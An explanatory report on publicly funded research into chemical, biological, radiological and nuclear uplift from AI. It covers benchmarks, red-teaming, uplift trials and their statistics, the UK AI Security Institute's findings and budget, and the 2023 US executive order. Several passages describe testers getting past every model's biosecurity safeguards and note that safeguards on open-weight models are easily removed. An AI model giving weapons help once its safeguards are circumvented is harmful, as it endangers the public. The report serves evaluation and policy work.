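# Government-funded research on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI systems

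## What the research measures and how governments pay for it

Since 2023, public bodies in the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have paid for research on whether AI systems make it easier to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Most of the research concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Government bodies, national laboratories, consulting firms and AI companies carry out the work.

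Companies train AI models on a large amount of published science, and users can ask them follow-up questions at any hour. The worry is that someone who would once have needed years of training or an expert's help to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon could now do it with a chatbot. Research therefore needs to measure what people can do with a chatbot that they could not do with a search engine, which testing the chatbot's knowledge alone does not show.

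### Uplift and the four kinds of weapon

Uplift is how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with other resources, usually the internet alone. A model that reproduces a textbook page gives almost no uplift if anyone can find the page in a minute. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show.

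Uplift also depends on who the person is and what they are trying to do. A threat model is an explicit description of who might do harm, with what skills and resources, and by what route. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that the definition of uplift should follow from the threat model. If the worry is a lone, unskilled person with poor equipment, researchers might count how many participants finish a task in the time allowed. Governments can learn very little about such a person from a study that gives participants expensive software. For a different actor with a different aim, the better measure might be how much of a harmless stand-in substance each participant produces.

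Chemical weapons use toxic chemicals, and biological weapons use living organisms or their toxins. Radiological weapons cause harm through radiation or contamination, without a nuclear explosion. Nuclear weapons release energy by fission or fusion.

These weapons also differ in what stops an amateur from making them, and this matters more for AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico contrast biology with nuclear weapons. States can limit nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that a bomb needs, and no chatbot can supply that. Biological materials are far more common, so skill is one of the main barriers. Chemical weapons probably fall in between, since international controls cover some of the ingredients but making the weapon also takes skill. Analysts at the European Leadership Network, a think tank, therefore think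 language models are more likely to help terrorists with chemical and biological agents than with nuclear or radiological ones.

Nuclear weapons also differ in that much of the important knowledge about them is secret. US law treats weapon-design information as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. An AI company therefore cannot easily write a test of the most dangerous nuclear knowledge, or grade the answers, without the government's help. The US nuclear agency helped Anthropic with a classifier, in this case a program that sorts text into harmful and harmless.

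The strength of the skill barrier in biology is disputed. People who find it reassuring usually have in mind tacit knowledge, which is practical skill learned by doing and hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. They work at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also builds tests of AI models. If they are right, modest uplift could matter a good deal.

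### Benchmarks

The cheapest way to test a model is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Specialists write the questions and agree on what counts as a correct answer. Researchers run the model on the whole set, preferably several times, because its answers vary. They also give the questions to human experts and use the experts' average score as the baseline. Anyone with access to the set can run it on the next model a month later, so benchmarks are good for tracking progress.

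A high score on a question-and-answer benchmark shows that a model has expert-level knowledge, but not whether it can carry out long, many-step work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) attempts to test this with tasks that combine biology with software, in which the model works as an agent, using tools over many steps. Leading models already match or beat human experts on it. However, the test does not include a human user. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice when an answer is wrong, and expert-written questions full of technical terms hide both problems.

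A model may score low because it lacks the ability, because the testers prompted it badly, or because its safeguards (the refusals and filters that stop it from giving harmful help) blocked its answers. *ABC-Bench* left refused answers out of its analysis. That makes sense for measuring what a model can do, but the scores do not show what an ordinary user of the finished product would get.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard that deals with much of this. It asks companies to report the exact model version, which safeguards were active, how many questions the test had, who the human experts were, and how uncertain the score is. It also asks that each report state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability. This is probably the most useful item, because without it a company can call almost any score reassuring after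 the fact.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, experts pose as malicious users to see what a model would provide. Signature Science (2025), a Texas consulting firm that sells the service to governments and AI developers, says its chemical and biological threat specialists run scenarios as an attacker would, look for weaknesses in the model, and check whether its answers are scientifically accurate. They flag cases where the model gives hard-to-find information that could help someone do harm.

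This is a good way to find surprises because an expert can follow a hunch, rephrase a question or follow up on a partial answer, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. A single success proves that the model can provide a certain kind of help and, if safeguards were on, that someone can bypass them.

Red-teaming cannot show how often a model would give dangerous help, or how much that help would matter to someone less skilled than the red-teamer, who is an expert and knows which question to ask next and which answers to discard. There is usually no comparison group either, so the exercise does not show how far the same person would have got with a search engine. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes red-teaming as useful for proving that a dangerous capability exists, but not for establishing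 uplift across a population of non-experts.

### Uplift trials

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people given an AI system with a control group without one. Researchers begin with a threat model and choose a safe substitute for the dangerous task. They recruit people with roughly the right level of skill and assign them to the two groups, ideally at random. Both groups can use the internet. Graders then score the work without knowing which group produced it.

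The task can be a written plan, a set of problems on a computer, or practical work in a wet lab, where people handle real biological or chemical materials. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, ran a planning trial with 527 non-experts across all four domains, using a model that Amazon had not yet released. Some participants planned with the model from the start. Others used only a search engine, and some of them returned on a second day to revise their plans with the model. At least two technical experts and two operational experts scored each plan.

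The researchers defined material uplift in advance as an improvement on at least one measure that was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological domain met this definition. Yet the graders judged the model's instruction to be expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases, 68% of the radiological, 26% of the nuclear and 19% of the biological. A red team would have had something alarming to report in every domain, but in three of them people with the model did not outperform the control group, who used a search engine, by enough to meet the definition. Amazon added safeguards before wider release, and in a retest the model no longer crossed the thresholds.

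The radiological result is in some tension with the expectation that AI will matter most for chemistry and biology, but does not refute it. Graders in the trial assessed written plans that nobody carried out, so the result reflects the difficulty of obtaining radioactive material only through their estimates.

Trials have their own problems. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials in biosecurity and other fields. Real attackers do not volunteer, so students and professionals stand in for them. People in the control group can break the rules and use AI, because the tools are widely available. Participants know whether they have been given the AI, and their expectations may change how they work. A company can update the model during the trial without telling anyone. Each trial also tests only one route to harm, and one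 interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on others.

A trial's results also become outdated quickly. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new model, but to repeat a trial they must recruit new participants, and by then the public has become better at using AI.

### An invented trial, with numbers

Suppose 80 novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, 40 with an AI model and 40 with the internet alone. Eight people in the AI group succeed (20%), and four in the control group do (10%). The risk ratio is the AI group's success rate divided by the control group's. Here it is 2, so the AI appears to have doubled people's chances of success.

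But that result rests on twelve successes. If two of the eight had dropped a tube, and two more people in the control group had got lucky, the score would have been six against six and the ratio 1, which means no effect at all. Statisticians express this with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. The standard method works on the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error is

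√(1/8 − 1/40 + 1/4 − 1/40) ≈ 0.57

Multiplying by 1.96 gives about 1.12, and raising *e* to that power gives about 3.06. Dividing and multiplying the ratio of 2 by 3.06 gives an interval from 0.65 to 6.1, so the AI might have made people a third less likely to succeed, or six times as likely. The largest terms under the root, 1/8 and 1/4, come from the numbers of successes, so a trial with very few successes will give a wide interval even if many people take part.

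| People per group | Successes with AI | Successes without AI | Risk ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 (20%) | 4 (10%) | 2.0 | 0.65 to 6.1 |
| 400 | 80 (20%) | 40 (10%) | 2.0 | 1.4 to 2.8 |

With ten times as many novices, or 800, and the same success rates, the interval would no longer include 1, and the researchers could say with some confidence that the AI helped. A trial of that size would require a very large laboratory.

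*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a wet lab for eight weeks. On the main outcome, 4 of 77 succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 without. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that AI had no effect.

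Results depend on the kind of task as much as on the number of participants. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 57 novices worked on biology benchmarks at a computer, and those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. A government that read only this study would judge the risk very differently from one that read only the wet-lab trial. Tacit knowledge may explain part of the gap, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the wet-lab trial's chat transcripts in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* and found that the models had often given bad advice. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes, so the wet-lab result is already a poor guide to the effect of current models.

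Romero-Severson and colleagues, whose pilot had ten participants, would drop significance tests in this field and instead record in detail where people get stuck. That could help a company decide where to put safeguards, but it would be less useful to a minister who wants to know how big the problem is.

### How public money reaches the work

Governments pay for this research most directly by hiring scientists. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has its own chemical and biological team. Staff scientists can handle secret material and build experience from one model to the next, but governments have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

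Governments also buy the work from outside firms under contract, as the European Commission does for CBRN risk assessment. A government can specify what it will receive under a contract, but it has less say over the result of a grant, which usually supports a project that a university or charity has proposed. Some governments use national laboratories such as Los Alamos, which already have secure buildings and weapons experts.

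The last route is for an agency to lend its experts' time to a company, as the US nuclear agency did with Anthropic. The public pays through the experts' salaries, so the amount may not appear as a separate line in any budget.

Even a published figure may not be money spent. In the United States, an authorisation is a law that permits a programme and often suggests a sum, but it does not provide funding by itself, as the Congressional Research Service's *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* explains. An appropriation gives an agency money for a purpose, usually for a fixed period. The agency then makes an obligation, for instance by signing a contract. The Congressional Budget Office defines an obligation as a legally binding commitment. Cash leaves the Treasury only later, as an outlay. Money that the agency does not obligate in time expires.

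A ceiling is the most that a contract or similar arrangement may pay. In October 2025 Signature Science announced an agreement to develop chemical and biological benchmarks for CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which was then called CAISI and before that the AI Safety Institute. The agreement lets the centre place individual orders under a ceiling of $3 million. It is a "basic ordering agreement", which sets terms for future orders. Under the *Basic ordering agreements* section of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the US government's purchasing rules, such an agreement is not a contract.

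Suppose Congress authorises $10 million for AI testing and appropriates $6 million. The agency then signs an ordering agreement with a $3 million ceiling and places one order for $400,000. A news report could accurately cite any of these figures, but the government has committed only the $400,000. British and European budgets use different terms, but their figures need the same care.

### Why many results stay unpublished

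The public may not see all the research that governments fund, because publishing it can create an information hazard, which is a risk that arises when true information reaches people who could misuse it. For example, an attacker could learn where to rely on a model from a report that it gave accurate help with one step in making a weapon and poor help with another. Test questions can also be hazardous, since a good question about a weapon may reveal which problem is worth solving.

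Commercial secrecy also limits access to results. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, nine were public and four were under review. The researchers did not expect to publish the other three, for proprietary or security reasons. One interviewee complained that even published company reports often leave out how much time participants had, or whether the test was a multiple-choice exam or a planning exercise.

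Some of this withholding is clearly justified, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a careful study from a careless one. Hong and colleagues asked an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts to weigh the risks of publishing, and the board approved. The board was not fully independent of the trial's funders, because two of them, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body), each had a seat on it. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that companies leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publish that party's statement alongside the results. This works only if the third party has staff who can assess the details.

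## The UK AI Security Institute's chemical and biological team

The British government began paying for this kind of testing in 2023. In April, ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. In November, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, they made the taskforce a permanent body called the AI Safety Institute.

The institute published its first test results in May 2024. Its researchers had asked unnamed leading models more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions, and several models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The researchers also bypassed the safeguards on every model they tested. Later that year, the institute and its American counterpart, now CAISI, published joint tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Until December 2025, however, the institute shared its results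 mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, changed the AI Safety Institute's name to the AI Security Institute (AISI). Kyle said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, and would not work on bias or free speech. This probably changed little for the chemical and biological team, since weapons had been among the institute's concerns from the start. Kyle also said the institute would work with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm.

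### Staff, partners and access to models

The team tests what models know about chemistry and biology, whether they can write laboratory instructions, and whether they can help when an experiment goes wrong. It also runs studies with human participants, some of them in a wet lab, and compares models with the risk thresholds that AI companies have set for themselves. Its published results do not cover radiological or nuclear weapons.

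The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not appear to publish the size of the team. On an undated recruitment page, it reports more than 30 technical staff across all subjects, including some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, but that number is probably years old. AISI's director is Adam Beaumont, who wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that he had joined only a few months earlier.

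The staff depend on companies for access to the models they test. Companies provide it through an API, a connection over which a program can send a model thousands of questions. Sometimes they do so before the public release, which gives them time to fix problems. The safeguards sometimes differ from those on the public version, and a version with fewer refusals lets the staff better judge what the model can do.

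The companies grant this access voluntarily, however, so AISI has to stay on good terms with the firms it assesses. That may be one reason it doesn't name models in its published trends. It also cannot require deeper access. AISI often cannot fine-tune a model (train it further on chosen examples), and it does not always give a model as much computing time or as many tools as the model could use. Its scores may therefore underestimate what a determined attacker could get from a model.

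AISI has agreements with some of the largest AI developers, including a research memorandum with Google DeepMind and a partnership with Microsoft, announced in May 2026, that covers tests of high-risk capabilities and safeguards. Unlike the companies, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) can provide scientists who already work on defence against chemical and biological weapons, with laboratories at Porton Down in the south of England. AISI and Dstl have said little publicly about their work together.

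### What models know

The fullest public account of the team's work is the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It draws on two years of tests of more than 30 systems dating from 2022 to October 2025, so its results are more than a year behind the frontier. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as an accessible summary meant to cut through hype and misinformation.

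The institute wrote two private sets of questions, one in chemistry and one in biology, each with more than 280 questions. The questions are open-ended, so a model cannot guess from a list of options, and they cover experimental design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. The human baseline came from PhD holders or "equivalent professionals", such as someone with at least four years in biosecurity policy. Policy experience is an odd qualification for answering questions about laboratory technique, and counting it as equivalent may have lowered the human score a little.

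Experts averaged 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry questions. In biology, the best models scored about 40% below the experts in 2022, passed them at the start of 2024, and scored up to 60% above them by 2025. Relative to the experts, the models did less well in chemistry.

These percentages are relative to the experts' score, so they are easy to misread. If PhD-level experts score 38%, a model that does 60% better gets about 61% of the marks (38 × 1.6) and still loses more than a third.

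Chance does not explain a gap of that size. AISI ran each question ten times and worked out a success rate for each. It then calculated the standard error by dividing the spread of those rates by the square root of the number of questions. Success rates lie between 0 and 1, so their standard deviation can hardly exceed 0.5, and with 280 questions the standard error is at most about

0.5 / √280 ≈ 0.03

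or three percentage points, against a gap of 23. But this formula covers only the luck of which questions the institute happened to ask. It leaves out the uncertainty in the human baseline and any mistakes in the marking. Language models did the marking for the troubleshooting questions, and AISI itself says that checking such automatic graders remains a significant focus of its work.

### Novices writing protocols

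A protocol is a set of step-by-step instructions for laboratory work. Writing one is closer than answering questions to what a would-be attacker needs, because the writer has to plan a whole procedure and leave nothing essential out. A model takes seconds to write a protocol that would take an expert several hours.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) scores protocols from 1 to 10, again with language models as graders. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one essential component and would not work. In late 2024, models began to produce protocols that passed. AISI then had some of these tested in a wet lab, and they proved feasible. The lab tests are important because the scores rely on language models to grade the work of other language models.

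The team also ran an uplift trial in which non-experts wrote protocols for a virology procedure, some with frontier models and others with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the AI group (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is the institute's strongest published evidence of uplift. The figure is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so it does not mean the AI group was nearly five times as likely to succeed.

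The odds of success are the number of people who succeed divided by the number who fail. If 10 people in 100 succeed, the chance is 10% and the odds are 10 to 90, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives odds of 0.52, which is a chance of 34%. So in this case the AI group would be 3.4 times as likely to succeed. The gap between the two measures grows as the task gets easier for the control group:

| Success with the internet alone | Success with AI, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | How many times as likely |
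|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 10% | 34% | 3.4 |
| 30% | 67% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

The trend report does not include either group's success rate, so readers cannot tell which row is closest to the truth. The difference matters for policy. In the first row, one in five novices can use AI to do a task that almost none could do without it. In the last row, half of the novices could already do the task with a search engine, so much of the risk would come from the internet itself.

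The report also omits the number of participants, but the confidence interval gives a clue. On the logarithmic scale used for the invented trial earlier, the standard error is

(ln 7.9 − ln 2.8) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.26

if the interval is the usual 95% one. With an odds ratio of 4.7, a simple comparison of two groups needs at least about 260 protocols to reach that precision. If each person wrote one, this was a large trial by the standards of the field. If each person wrote several, it may have been much smaller.

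Even a large trial of this kind measures only planning, and novices in the 153-person laboratory trial got no clear benefit from AI in practical work. Not all other planning studies match AISI's results. The biological plans in Amazon's trial did not show material uplift, though its participants planned a whole operation and AISI's wrote one protocol. It seems plausible that a model helps a lot with a well-defined technical document and less with the rest of an operation.

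### Help when an experiment goes wrong

Experiments fail for small reasons that a protocol may not mention, so a novice who can ask someone experienced what went wrong has a big advantage. Biologists who think a lack of tacit knowledge will stop amateurs often mean that amateurs lack this kind of help. If a chatbot can provide it, the barrier is lower than those biologists think.

Some of the team's open-ended questions describe common problems in experimental work. Experts scored 44% on these questions in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model that AISI tested did so. The best model scored almost 90% higher than the experts in biology, or about 83%.

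A second set of questions adds photographs. The AI Security Institute based the questions on problems that a novice would meet while following a protocol, such as contamination or a confusing instrument reading, and worded them as a novice might, rather than in the expert phrasing of most benchmarks. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Until mid-2025, models gave much worse advice than a PhD student in a relevant laboratory would have given, but then models did better than the experts for the first time.

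None of this shows that a person at the bench would notice the problem, photograph the right thing and follow the advice correctly. To test this, the team has run studies in which novices do practical work in a wet lab with a model's help. AISI has published two sentences about these studies, reporting that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have access to a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed.

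This is weak evidence. The account does not include how many novices succeeded, or how many would have done so with a search engine, so it does not measure uplift. The link between using the model and succeeding is also hard to interpret. The model's advice may have helped, but people who are more determined, or who get further into the task, also have more reason to keep asking questions, and they would have done better anyway. AISI has said it aims to publish more of this work.

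### Where models still struggled

The models failed most clearly at designing plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. This design work is done on a computer before any laboratory work, and the models acted as agents with access to web search and biological software. In the easier version of the test, AISI told them which database entries to fetch. In the harder version, they had to work out what they needed and where to find it. By 2025, models could do this from high-level instructions, but they struggled to complete a design from start to finish. For example, they would put the pieces together in the wrong order.

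The AI Security Institute nevertheless calls AI-assisted plasmid design a major shift and suggests that work which used to take weeks might now take days. A model that makes mistakes could still save that much time for a user skilled enough to catch them. A novice who doesn't notice that a design's parts are in the wrong order will end up with a failed design, and may not find out why. This result therefore suggests more uplift for trained people than for amateurs, at least with 2025 models. It is probably out of date, given how well leading models did on *ABC-Bench* in 2026.

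### Safeguards against biological misuse

AISI also red-teams models' safeguards, because a dangerous capability poses less risk if the model refuses to help people who would misuse it. Its testers have found a way around the safeguards of every system they have tested, and each method worked across many kinds of harmful request.

Bypassing safeguards now takes more effort, though. AISI tested the safeguards against biological misuse in two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 10 minutes to bypass the first system's safeguards and more than seven hours for the second's, roughly 40 times as long. A novice would presumably need far longer. Companies guard against biological misuse more heavily than almost any other kind, and the same models' safeguards were often much easier to bypass for other types of request.

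The AI Security Institute found that more capable models were not noticeably safer. Models' scores on a general science benchmark explained only about 10% of the variation in how well they resisted attack. Resistance seems to depend on how much work a company puts into its defences.

The seven-hour figure also comes from only one attack on one system. It is of little use for judging open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Removing their safeguards takes few resources, and the developer cannot fix a weakness in copies people already have. In late 2025 the best open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones, according to outside data that AISI cites. If the same gap holds for biology, a similar model will be available without safeguards less than a year after a company releases a carefully safeguarded one. That delay is still useful, but only if governments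 act during it, for example by improving disease surveillance or controls on who can order synthetic DNA.

### What AISI keeps private

AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and the methods behind them to prevent misuse, and it does not name the models or companies in its charts. Keeping the questions secret also keeps them out of training data. Companies may train their next models on text that includes a public benchmark's questions and answers, which raises scores without any gain in ability.

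Outsiders have to take much of the work on trust because they cannot rerun the tests, see whether the questions cover anything an attacker would need to know, or compare one company's model with another's. For example, a biologist who suspects that the questions test book learning more than practical judgement has no way to check.

The missing figures weaken some findings more than others. The claim that models have overtaken experts at answering questions is fairly safe, because the gap is large and independent benchmarks support it. The protocol result is harder to judge without the success rates. The novice laboratory studies cannot support any conclusion about the size of the risk until AISI publishes numbers. Group sizes and success rates would be of almost no use to an attacker, so the risk of misuse does not explain why AISI has not published them. Ministers and officials may have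 seen a fuller version than the public has.

### The second report and the change of government

The 2023 Biological Security Strategy aims to make Britain resilient by 2030 to biological threats, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a yearly implementation report published in July 2026, lists a second Frontier AI Trends Report among the government's aims for the next twelve months. The second report is meant to assess models' abilities in biology and inform policy. It does not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, though the deadline runs to July 2027.

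Ministers were more worried in that document than the first trends report's cautious language might suggest. They wrote that new technology is giving people greater access, at low cost, to the skills and knowledge needed for high-risk research, which creates opportunities for hostile actors who want biological weapons. They added that these capabilities are developing faster than policy can adapt.

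They proposed only to look at options for new laws, including laws to reduce risks from AI's abilities in biology, "as soon as parliamentary time allows". They would also decide whether to make the guidance on screening synthetic DNA orders a legal requirement. Such screening would make a chatbot's advice less useful to an attacker, who would still have to get hold of the material.

The ministers who made these promises have left office. The UK government now labels the document a publication of "the 2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", and a new government can drop or rewrite its predecessor's plans.

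So far, the visible changes for AISI concern its role more than whether it continues to exist. In October 2026 it was still a directorate of the science department. On 22 September the prime minister committed the UK to work towards principles and standards for the secure development of the most capable AI systems. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, the institute expects to play a key part in this work, together with companies and bodies such as CAISSI.

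The institute argues that some risks now arise while a company is still developing a model. This would change the value of pre-release testing, which is based on the assumption that the danger begins when the public gets access. AISI hopes that the practices it works out with developers could later inform formal technical standards, but it is not seeking to make them compulsory, so the chemical and biological team still depends on the companies' goodwill for access.

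### The money

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which funds it from the department's budget. The £100 million of 2023 was start-up money for the taskforce and was not tied to a single year. The institute's budget for the 2025–26 financial year was about £66 million, which covers all its work, including work on cyber-attacks, AI systems that escape human control, and the emotional effects of chatbots.

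No figure for the chemical and biological team's share of AISI's spending appears to be public. Headcount would be a poor guide even if AISI published it, because the cost of this work varies widely between studies. Running a few hundred questions through a new model is cheap once the questions exist. A trial with novices in a wet lab needs space, materials, supervisors and weeks of participants' time. A small team that runs several such trials could easily spend more than a larger one that runs only benchmarks.

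The institute also funds outside research. In March 2025 it opened a £5 million Challenge Fund, with grants of up to £200,000 each. The fund covers safeguards, the control of AI systems, alignment (getting systems to do what their developers intend) and society's resilience to AI. The safeguards work could make models harder to misuse for weapons, and some of the resilience work may also help. But the fund was not set up to measure CBRN uplift, so counting the whole £5 million would overstate spending on that subject.

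In the July 2026 document, the UK government announced £115 million to improve the country's defences against threats from AI, which includes using AI for biological security and reducing the risks from autonomous AI agents. It did not split the sum between these purposes or say how much, if any, would go to AISI. It also announced £580 million for a new laboratory at Porton Down for Dstl, AISI's partner, but the laboratory is for research into protection against biological threats in general.

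A smaller programme, the £2 million Biosecurity Frontiers competition, pays companies and universities to develop ways to detect and treat disease and protect people from it. Britain is therefore spending far more on defences that would work against any outbreak than on finding out how much AI adds to the danger. These priorities are reasonable, since a natural pandemic would require the same defences. Still, AISI's results are supposed to help ministers decide how quickly to build those defences.

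### MI5's AI Threat Assessment Centre

AISI can measure how much a model would help a novice, but it has no spies or informants to find out whether anyone is seeking that help. On 13 October 2026, the government moved to combine such measurements with intelligence on actual attempts, when Ken McCallum, the director general of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre in an annual speech.

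The centre sits inside MI5 and draws on experts from AISI, the National Crime Agency and the National Cyber Security Centre (Constantin, 2026, *MI5 opens an AI threat centre*). McCallum said its job was to "separate the bluster from the realities". MI5 already has similar centres for terrorism and threats from states. McCallum said the new centre would give ministers "a single version of the truth", where departments might otherwise offer competing views.

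A single view is convenient for ministers, but it risks hiding how much the evidence in this field conflicts. A joint assessment will be more useful if it reports that disagreement.

MI5 chief McCallum's greatest concern about the misuse of AI was that terrorists might develop biological weapons or even create new pathogens, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). This has not happened yet, but MI5 has caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. That is some evidence of intent to misuse AI, but not evidence that any of them has used it to seek a biological weapon.

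Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, who studies biological weapons, thinks states and well-resourced groups are the more immediate concern. Constantin quotes Lentzos as saying that AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not remove the need for it. Materials, equipment and delivery also remain large barriers, and a chatbot does little to lower them.

If Lentzos is right, the human trials AISI has published so far address the less pressing threat model. They tested novices, so they cannot show how much faster a trained microbiologist would work with the same model. The plasmid tests come closer to that question, because a skilled user could correct the model's errors, but those tests had no human users. AISI has said it will measure how much AI helps people at a range of skill levels with complex scientific tasks.

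## The 2023 US executive order and the homeland security review

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, President Joe Biden signed an executive order directing American agencies to work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. An executive order is a president's written instruction to the federal government. It takes effect without a vote in Congress, but it provides no money, and the next president can revoke it. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025.

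### What Biden told agencies to do

Published as the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the order fills 36 pages and covers subjects from civil rights to visas. It gives deadlines in days from the signing, which work out as follows for the main CBRN tasks:

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Make developers of powerful models report on their safety measures and red-team results | Commerce | 28 January 2024 |
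| Sign a contract for a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity | Defense | 27 February 2024 |
| Report to the president on how AI could help people make CBRN weapons | Homeland Security | 27 April 2024 |
| Write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA | White House science office | 27 April 2024 |
| Start work on benchmarks and write red-teaming guidelines | Commerce | 26 July 2024 |
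| Plan tools that test models for nuclear, biological and chemical threats | Energy | 26 July 2024 |
| Write guidelines for checking whether federal data could help weapon-makers | Chief Data Officer Council | 26 July 2024 |

The reporting rule applied to "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that do well, or could easily be modified to do well, at tasks that pose a serious security risk. Its first example was a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use CBRN weapons. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which was sensible because testers often get around them.

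Since nobody can know a model's abilities before testing it, Commerce was to start with the amount of computing used in training. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The second threshold was a thousand times lower, presumably because a small specialised model could still be dangerous. The amount of computing is easy to measure but is only a rough guide to ability, and developers learn to get the same performance from less of it.

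Until Commerce finished its red-teaming guidelines, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for biological weapons risks. The order did not require them to run such tests, so a company that had run none had no results to report.

### The homeland security review

The Department of Homeland Security's Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office prepared the report to the president. A December 2018 law authorizes the office, according to GAO, Congress's audit agency. Its staff consulted AI and CBRN specialists, the Department of Energy, AI companies, academics and outside model evaluators. They finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department published it in June, according to the trade news site MeriTalk. The office seems to have relied on these consultations rather than running its own uplift trial or benchmark.

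Biden had asked about all four kinds of weapon, but the office wrote mainly about chemical and biological ones. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, explained the choice to Nover in *How the Department of Homeland Security’s WMD office sees the AI threat*. She said that AI had advanced further in chemistry and biology, that some models already contained relevant formulas, and that the Department of Energy, which specialises in radiological and nuclear threats, was writing a separate classified report. As a result, the public learned almost nothing from this exercise about radiological and nuclear weapons.

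The office's main warning was that wide access to advanced AI could improve attackers' ability to "conceptualize and conduct CBRN attacks", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Worst-Case Scenarios Under Review by Homeland Threats Team* (2024). It also found that gaps in chemical and biological security rules, and in their enforcement, could combine with AI to make dangerous research more likely, whether deliberate or accidental.

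Other findings were more reassuring. Axios (2024) reported that some specialised chemical and biological models of the time had high failure rates and made things up. Attackers would also still need a laboratory, though Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024) notes the office's concern about cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. Callahan told Nover that the review had left her "more sanguine", partly because making a weapon remains hard. The need for a laboratory is now a stronger reason for reassurance than the models' errors, since by 2025 frontier models were outscoring experts on the British institute's questions.

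Several recommendations concerned testing. The office wanted a standard framework under which outside experts would test models before release and developers would report hazards afterwards. It also proposed sets of questions for language models, with thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses". FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges* said it was unclear what this would involve. The proposal resembles a later request by McCaslin and colleagues for testers to state in advance which results would rule a danger in or out.

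Another proposal was for the government to train evaluators and red teams on specific threats if they passed background checks or held security clearances. This would help because testers who don't know which information is dangerous can't recognise it in a model's answer, and the government can't simply publish a list.

The office also recommended closer oversight of remote laboratories, customer checks for high-risk tools, and criteria for keeping some sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases that developers could use to train AI models. People who reported a hazard, including one they had created by accident, might receive protection from prosecution.

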